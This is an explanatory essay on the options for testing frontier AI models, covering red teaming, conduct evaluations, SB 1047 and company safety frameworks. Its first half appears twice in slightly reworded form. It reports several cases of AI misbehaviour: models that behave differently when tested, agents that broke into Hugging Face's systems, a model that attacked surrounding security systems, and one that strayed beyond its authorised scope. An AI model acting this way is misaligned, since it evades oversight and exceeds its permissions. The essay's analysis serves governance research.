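# Between mandatory testing and no testing of frontier AI models

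## What it means to test a frontier model, and the options between all and none

A frontier model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A developer trains one very large program on text, code and images, and people use it for tasks as different as tutoring, programming and medical research. Testing such a model means trying to find out whether it could do serious harm and whether its safeguards work, preferably before it is released to the public. The leading companies already run such tests, and the dispute is over what the law should add. The strictest option is to bar every frontier model from sale until it passes a test, and the loosest is to require no test at all. Most of what governments and companies have tried so far falls between the two.

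Definitions of "frontier" vary. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for governing these models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined them as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They wrote "could" because nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead included any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

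Neither definition is easy to write into a statute, so lawmakers have often relied on the amount of computing power used in training, which can be counted. It is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2×10^25, ten thousand times as much. In 2023, American officials chose a threshold of 10^26, five times the GPT-4 figure.

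### What the testers do

In a capability evaluation, testers try to find out what a model can do, including harmful things. They write tasks that stand in for steps of a real attack, give the model tools and several attempts, and use whatever methods draw out its abilities, since weak testing would understate the danger. They then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which further tests or safeguards become due. The most important comparison is with what people could already do without the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

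A test can show that a model is able to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, but if the model fails, the test shows only that these testers could not get it to do so with the tools and number of attempts they had. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer tries and weaker tools than later users will. They add that even an accurate measurement of a model's ability does not measure risk, which also depends on who gets access and what other obstacles an attacker faces.

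If the model has the ability but the developer has trained it to refuse such requests, a safeguard test is an attempt to get past the refusal. The testers are often a "red team", a group of people or programs that play the attacker. Even simple attacks can work. Researchers found that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could be enough to defeat a model's safety training. If a red team fails, it has shown only that its own attacks did not work. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating that as evidence of low risk, because results vary with the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model.

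Tests of a model's own conduct examine what it tends to do when nobody is attacking it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so testing only their abilities would not have revealed the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that seeing a system complete a task also tells us little about when it will attempt one. The paper writes the behaviours and capabilities that matter in a given setting as $K_{relevant}$ and those that evaluators have adequately characterised as $K_{assessed}$, and a clean report covers only the latter.

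Evaluation awareness is a weakness particular to conduct tests. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently when tested. A good score may therefore mean that the model behaves well or that it recognised the test, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

An outside evaluator can also examine the company without testing the model. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the company's methods, test results and descriptions of the safeguards. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. A favourable review of this sort shows that a developer reasoned sensibly from the evidence it had, but the evidence itself may still be weak. Brundage and colleagues also complain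 that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague for anyone to verify.

### Five choices

Anyone who designs a testing regime has to decide which models or developers it covers, who runs the tests and when, what happens after a bad result, and who sees the results.

Using a capability threshold to decide which models must be tested is circular, because one has to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous enough to need testing. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, so a regime can use compute, or the developer's revenue or spending, to decide who must test, and use capability to decide what they must do about the result. But compute has become a less reliable proxy for capability, because developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and from letting a model compute for longer while it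 answers. Brundage and colleagues cite both as reasons not to base a rule on the initial training run. A narrower system, trained on the wrong sort of data, might also be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on every general benchmark.

The developer can test the model itself, since it knows the model best, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. It can also bring in a third-party evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the company, or give the model to a government institute. Outside evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had somewhere between 21 and 50, and the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Outside evaluators are also less independent than they sound. Ziosi and colleagues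 cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and might even have been able to veto publication of a bad finding. Evaluators who hope to get access to the developer's next model also have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

Most people who talk about testing mean pre-deployment testing, which happens before outside users get the model. By then the developer's own staff may have been using it for some time, and a thief could have copied it. Testers can begin earlier, on copies that the developer saves partway through training, and a risk assessment can be done before training starts. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training. Tests also need repeating after release, as users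 attach new tools to the model and find new ways to use it.

A bad result may only be recorded. It may oblige the developer to add safeguards, or to begin with a staged release, in which a few trusted users get the model first. Or it may bring in a body with blocking power, the legal authority to stop or suspend a model's release or use. Belfield describes how this could work. If independent tests do not show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator can order more tests, more safeguards or further training before it gives permission. Present-day audits have no such consequence. They "produce reports, not licenses", according to *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for formal operating permits.

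Who should see the test results is partly a security question. Publishing them lets scientists and customers check a developer's claims, but a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could give some help to anyone who reads it, and evaluators who reveal their methods may spoil the next test. One compromise is to give the full report to the company's board or a regulator and publish a redacted version. At present, private contracts between developers and evaluators often determine who sees the results, and outsiders rarely see the terms.

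### What "mandatory" can mean

People who call for mandatory testing may want quite different laws. Suppose testing shows that a developer's new model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon.

A law that requires only a test lets the developer release the model whatever the test finds. A law that requires publication also allows the release, but the developer must disclose the results, and any further pressure has to come from embarrassment, customers and courts. Under a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, its written rules for what it tests for and what it will do at each threshold. A developer with a lax framework can satisfy that audit and still release a model that tested badly. Only a law that requires the model to pass the test prevents that release.

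Specialists keep these duties separate. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists assessing risk, keeping risk below a threshold and disclosing safety information as separate requirements a regulator might impose. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, has one indicator for approval or licensing and another for legally required mitigation. Political debate tends to conflate these duties, which causes much of the disagreement. Many objections to requiring that a model pass a test have little force against requiring only that it be tested, and many arguments for mandatory testing fall well short of justifying a required pass.

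### The case for a required test

The case for mandatory testing starts from who bears the harm. A restaurant that serves bad fish loses the customers it makes ill. But when someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used the model, and the developer does not bear their losses. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a familiar market failure, in which the developer has too little reason to take precautions because it pays for them while outsiders receive much of the benefit. Buyers cannot easily correct this by choosing the safer product, because the developer has most of the information about what went wrong in development.

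Competition makes this worse, because a company that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if its managers want to wait. A rule that binds all companies removes this disadvantage. I find it hard to see how a voluntary promise could do the same.

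## What it means to test a frontier model, and the options between all and none

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer trains one very large program on text, code and images, and people then use it for tasks as different as tutoring, programming and medical research. Testing such a model means trying to find out whether it could do serious harm and whether the protections around it hold, preferably before its public release. The leading companies already run such tests, and the dispute is over what the law should add. The options range from banning the sale of any frontier model until it passes a test to requiring no tests at all. Most of what governments and companies have tried so far falls between these extremes.

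Definitions of "frontier" vary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for governing these models, defined them as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition includes models that only might have such abilities because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and examined it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead included any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

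Neither definition is easy to write into a statute, so lawmakers have often used something they can count, the amount of computation used to train a model. This is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2×10^25, ten thousand times as much. The threshold American officials chose in 2023, 10^26 FLOP, was five times the GPT-4 figure.

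### What the testers do

In a capability evaluation, testers try to find out what a model can do, including harmful things. They write tasks that stand in for steps of a real attack, then give the model tools, several attempts and whatever methods bring out its best performance, since a weaker effort would understate the danger. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which further tests or safeguards become due. In 2025, several companies tested whether new models could help with biological weapons, could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, and released them with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts.

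Evidence of this kind is better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. If a model walks a novice through a dangerous procedure, the testers know it can, but if it fails to, they know only that they couldn't get it to with the tools and number of attempts they had. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer tries and weaker tools than its later users will have. Risk also depends on who gets access to the model, what they could already do without it, and what other obstacles they face, so even an accurate measurement of a model's ability is not enough to measure risk.

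If the model has the ability but its developer has trained it to refuse such requests, a safeguard test is an attempt to get past the refusal. The test is often run by a "red team", a group of people or programs that play the attacker. The attacks can be very simple. Researchers found that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could defeat a model's safety training. If a red team doesn't get past the refusal, it has shown only that its own attacks failed. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating that as evidence of low risk, because results depend on the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model.

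Tests of a model's own conduct measure what it tends to do, whether or not anyone is attacking it. In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so tests of ability alone would have missed the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that seeing a system complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt one. The paper writes the behaviours and capabilities that matter in a given setting as $K_{relevant}$ and those that evaluators have adequately characterised as $K_{assessed}$, and a clean report covers only the latter.

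Evaluation awareness is a particular weakness of conduct tests. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently during tests. A good score may therefore mean that the model behaves well or that it recognised the test, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

An evaluator can also review the developer's work instead of testing the model. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4 and 4.1 models, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the company's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. A favourable review shows that a developer reasoned sensibly from the evidence it had, but that evidence may still be weak. Brundage and colleagues complain that companies'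 claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

### Five choices

Anyone who designs a testing regime has to decide which models or developers it covers, who does the testing and when, what happens after a bad result, and who sees the results.

A capability threshold is a circular way to decide which models must be tested, because one has to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous enough to need testing. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, so a regime can use compute, or the developer's revenue or spending, to decide who must test, and capability to decide what they must do about the result. But compute has become a less reliable proxy. Developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers. Brundage and colleagues cite both as reasons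 not to anchor a rule to the initial training run. A narrower system trained on the wrong sort of data might also be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on every general benchmark.

A developer can test its own model, which it knows best, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. It can also bring in a third-party evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the company, or give the model to a government institute. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff for frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50, and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported more than 100 technical staff. Outside evaluators are also not fully independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for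 the work, set its scope and might veto publication of a bad finding. Evaluators who hope to get access to the next model also have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

Most people who talk about testing mean pre-deployment testing, which happens before outside users get the model. By then the developer's own staff may have been using it for some time, and a thief could have copied it. Testers can begin earlier, on copies that the developer saves partway through training, and developers can assess risks before training starts. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment and 94% agreed that they should do so before training. Tests also need repeating after release, because users attach new tools to the model and find new ways to use it.

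A bad test result may simply be recorded. It may oblige the developer to add safeguards or to begin with a staged release, in which a few trusted users get the model first. Or it may bring in an authority with blocking power, the legal authority to stop or suspend a model's release or use. Belfield outlines how this could work. If independent tests do not show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator can order more tests, more safeguards or further training before it gives permission. Audits today usually have no such consequence. They "produce reports, not licenses", according to *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for formal operating permits.

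Who should see test results is partly a security question. Publishing them lets scientists and customers check a developer's claims. But a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen also gives readers some of that help, and revealing the test methods may spoil the next test. One compromise is to give the full report to the company's board or a regulator and a redacted version to the public. At present, private contracts between developers and evaluators often determine who sees the results, and outsiders rarely see the terms.

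### What "mandatory" can mean

People who call for mandatory testing may want quite different laws. Testing might show, for example, that a developer's new model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon.

If the law requires only a test, the developer can release the model as soon as it has run one, whatever the result. If the law also requires publication, the developer can still release the model but must disclose what it found, and any further pressure has to come from embarrassment, customers and courts. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, the written rules that say what it tests for and what it will do at each threshold. A developer with a lax framework can pass that audit and still release a model that did badly on the test. Of these options, only a law that requires the model to pass the test would prevent its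 release.

Specialists treat these duties as separate. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists assessing risk, keeping risk below a threshold and disclosing safety information as separate requirements a regulator might impose. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, has one indicator for approval or licensing and another for legally required mitigation. Political debate tends to conflate these duties, which causes some of the disagreement. Many objections to requiring models to pass a test have little force against a requirement only to test them. Many arguments for mandatory testing also fall well short of justifying a required pass.

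### The case for a required test

The case for mandatory testing rests on the harm a model can do to people who don't use it. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used the model themselves, and the developer doesn't bear their losses. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a familiar market failure, in which the developer has too little reason to take precautions because it pays for them while outsiders receive much of the benefit. Buyers cannot easily correct this by choosing the safer product, because the developer holds most of the information about what went wrong in development.

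Competition discourages longer testing, because a company that holds a model back for another month may lose customers to one that does not, even if its managers want to wait. A voluntary promise cannot remove that disadvantage, but a binding rule can if it covers all the competitors that matter. Governments face the same dilemma with one another, and a national law does little about a foreign developer that sells elsewhere.

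Advocates prefer a check beforehand to a penalty afterwards because some mistakes are hard to undo. A fine can't retrieve a model once outsiders have a copy. Drug makers, airlines, power stations and banks all need permission before they operate, and Anderljung and colleagues drew on those precedents to argue for licensing frontier models. They would have limited licensing to the highest-risk activities, where other rules look inadequate, and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. The biological tests of 2025 suggest that models are closer to meeting that condition, although the tests only failed to rule out a danger and did not demonstrate one.

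### The case against one

A required test costs money and time, and delaying the release of a useful model keeps it from doctors and programmers as well as from criminals. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, concede that small start-ups unable to afford even a light audit might give up on launching products. Belfield argues that a high compute threshold confines the burden to a few companies, for which compliance costs a small fraction of what the model did. But that estimate is based on one or two frontier training runs per company per year. Developers adjust their systems constantly, and an audit's conclusions can become outdated within days or weeks. Requiring a new test after every significant change would cost much more.

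If the required tests miss dangers, a certificate of safety may do harm by making people less careful. A law that names particular tests may also keep requiring them after models have outgrown them, because capabilities change from month to month while major legislation takes years. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Abolishing the requirement would not avoid the problem, since companies already rely partly on these same tests when they decide what to release. Weak tests are a much better reason to distrust a pass than to stop testing. A mandate can increase demand for evaluation, but whether that leads to better tests or merely quicker ones depends on somebody checking the evaluators.

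Large firms can also turn a testing rule to their advantage, because they spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than a newcomer can. They also have the experts, and a regulator without its own may end up adopting the industry's view of what is safe. *Frontier AI Regulation*, written partly by staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, acknowledges that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggests subsidies for smaller developers. Exempting small firms altogether is simpler, but a small firm with a dangerous model then escapes the test.

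A licence also gives officials political leverage. They can refuse or delay approval for bad reasons, and a company that needs their next approval will hesitate to oppose the government on other matters. China already requires security assessments for certain generative AI services, and its regulators place heavy weight on content controls and social stability. An opinion article in Observer offers China's system as a possible model for the United States, while cautioning about the difference in aims. A sceptic would see the same system as a warning. A statute could limit the grounds for refusal to named dangers, set a deadline for decisions and allow appeals to a court. Those protections work best when test results are clear, and at present many are not. A duty only to test and publish the results would give officials far less leverage.

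### American attempts before 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models before release, with outside experts taking part. That October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, describe their security and share the results of their safety tests. The order did not give officials the power to stop a release because of a bad test result.

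California's legislature went further in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took 10^26 FLOP to train and cost at least $100 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Digital Trends reported that developers would have had to write a safety protocol and build in the means for a full shutdown before training began. They would also have had to test the models before public release. OpenAI argued that the bill would stifle innovation and drive talent out of the state.

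Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gives two main reasons. The first is that the bill covered too few models. By regulating only the largest, it could create a false sense of security while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. The second is that it covered too many uses, because it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. Newsom wanted rules that depended on how a model was used. Such rules suit a system that screens loan applications, but they fit badly with the danger SB 1047 was meant to address, where an ordinary chat with a general-purpose model is the high-risk use and nobody has declared it as one. He asked a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and start-up founder, to propose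 guardrails for a later bill. Li had opposed SB 1047, as Fortune (2024) noted. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which ended the federal duty to report test results.

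## Companies' own rules: tests that deepen as a capability threshold nears

After the federal reporting duty ended, developers in the United States tested their models mainly under their own rules. Many companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Twelve did so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and six did not, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

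Most frameworks try to match the amount of testing to the danger. The developer runs inexpensive tests on every model and tests the worrying ones thoroughly. A model that breaks into well-defended systems needs a month of testing by a team of professional hackers, but one that struggles to find a bug in a practice program does not. The results determine what protections each model must have before release.

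### From a cheap test to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such events: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

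OpenAI's routine tests are automated. The company can now improve a model without a major training run, so new versions arrive too often for experts to examine each one at length. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated evaluations that can keep up, along with "deep dives" in which experts check that these evaluations measure the right things.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says outside assessors may do more as a member's model nears a threshold. For a model far from any threshold, an assessor might only confirm the developer's findings, by re-running some tests or checking whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes. For a model near or past a threshold, the assessor may also bring its own methods and try to break the safeguards. The forum presents these as current practices,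 not standards, and its members differ in how they use outside assessors.

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards and test those too. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and during development as well for those that reach Critical. OpenAI did not specify the Critical safeguards in advance, and its own rules require it to "halt further development" until it has. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

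The arrangement depends heavily on the cheap tests, because experts may never examine a model that wrongly looks harmless. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported in November 2026 on an Anthropic paper about such errors. A model may refuse a harmful request but comply after several follow-up questions, so a test with only one request will miss the problem. Developers also use AI models to grade large numbers of answers, and a grader may mark an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if it also includes the harmful information.

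One remedy is to put the burden of proof on the developer. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its rules required only for models that had crossed the threshold.

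### What sets off a test

OpenAI ties testing to releases. It measures the tracked abilities for each release that the framework covers, and also during development.

Anthropic used to decide when to repeat its full assessment of a model based on computation and time. Under its 2024 rules, it did so after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or after six months of later improvements to the model. The interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic found pushed its teams to prioritize the frequency of evaluations over their quality.

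Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, centres on a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff use. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to do the same. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so Anthropic can avoid a full review of every trivial update but also has discretion over which updates count as trivial.

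Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework is the only one of the twelve to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Google also pairs automated evaluations with red-teaming by specialists. But the framework relies heavily on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which make it hard for outsiders to predict what the company will do.

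Companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. For AI research, OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress, if AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. For example, if a normal year brings three times the compute and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double that rate would bring two such gains, or $9 \times 9 = 81$ times.

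Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 to address the case where AI makes up for a slowdown in human-led progress. The overall rate of progress would then stay flat, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. This choice is defensible because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it means AI could be doing a large share of the research without triggering the rule.

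The largest difference is in cybersecurity. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for it, but the four in Anthropic's current policy cover chemical and biological weapons (at two levels), sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. A model dangerous only because of its hacking ability would be Critical under OpenAI's rules without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds.

### Two staged releases

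Anthropic nevertheless held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving it to selected users instead of the general public. The company's thresholds would have allowed a wider release, because its firm commitments to delay apply only to models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. On 2 April, Anthropic added a clarification to the policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if no rule requires it. The restriction is good evidence that a company will sometimes do more than its rules demand, but weaker evidence for the rules themselves, since they would have allowed a less cautious decision.

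OpenAI's rules played a larger part in its handling of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that recent evaluations and expert assessments meant the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including in training. It also said it would give government agencies and safety organisations the model to test.

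The next round of tests shows why a company needs experts as well as benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But the flaws were already public, so they might have been in the model's training data. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack on a hardened browser that let it run commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model was Critical, the first the company had placed at that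 level.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough for such a model. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own training, so much depended on the other safeguards, which include separate programs that detect misuse and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. It used the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation during which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the security systems in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, though a model that recognized it was being tested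 could get the same score.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The monitoring uses about 20% of compute, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

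OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. It then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls and kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the break-in and the early findings about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. The framework's instruction to halt applies only until OpenAI has specified what Critical safeguards must achieve, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. The company was also rewriting the framework during the same weeks. It may have made all these decisions well, but an outsider could not have used the framework's 2025 text to show that any of them was bad.

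A later case shows that OpenAI's tests could stop a release. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. The reported problem was the model's conduct, which a capability threshold does not measure. OpenAI now asks for more evidence of good conduct throughout training. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release.

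### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

An obvious objection is that companies can rewrite their own rules. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each would need. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, recounts in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 kept the same logic, allowing the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds or already had the required safeguards.

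Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, separated what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, which are more demanding, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic no longer promises to meet these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

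Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so if one careful company stops while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

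Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. In that second case, Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good. Neither promise covers a rival that is close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to. A promise would matter most in a close race, because that is when a company would be most tempted to cut corners.

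Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might withdraw important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He expected the change to upset some of the people who had come to see the policy as a commitment Anthropic could not back out of. A critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that if the commitment had always depended on competitors, the policy could have said so directly. The critic said the old text had been clear about when Anthropic would pause, and called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a "massive" change.

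The critic has the stronger argument. A right to amend a promise is different from a condition written into it, because people rely on the promise until it is amended. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic did not break its rules by changing them, but people worry about rules of this kind because companies can change them without breaking them. The policy now requires the company to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

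Whether Anthropic was right to change the policy is harder to judge. If a long pause by one company would give the lead to a less careful one, a promise to pause could make things worse, and the company might not keep it when a pause was actually required. OpenAI's pause does not settle this, because a rival could gain little in two weeks. But if Anthropic is right, the case for voluntary frameworks is weaker. Anthropic itself concludes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

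The new policy did add some outside scrutiny. If a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, an outside reviewer must examine an almost unredacted version. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by comparing itself with its rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

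OpenAI's rules, like Anthropic's, take rivals into account. A clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could weaken standards across the industry, since each company could cite another's conduct to justify loosening its own rules.

### What an outside grader found

Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the matter, to 100%. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored the criteria under three of the headings and another scored those under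 the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

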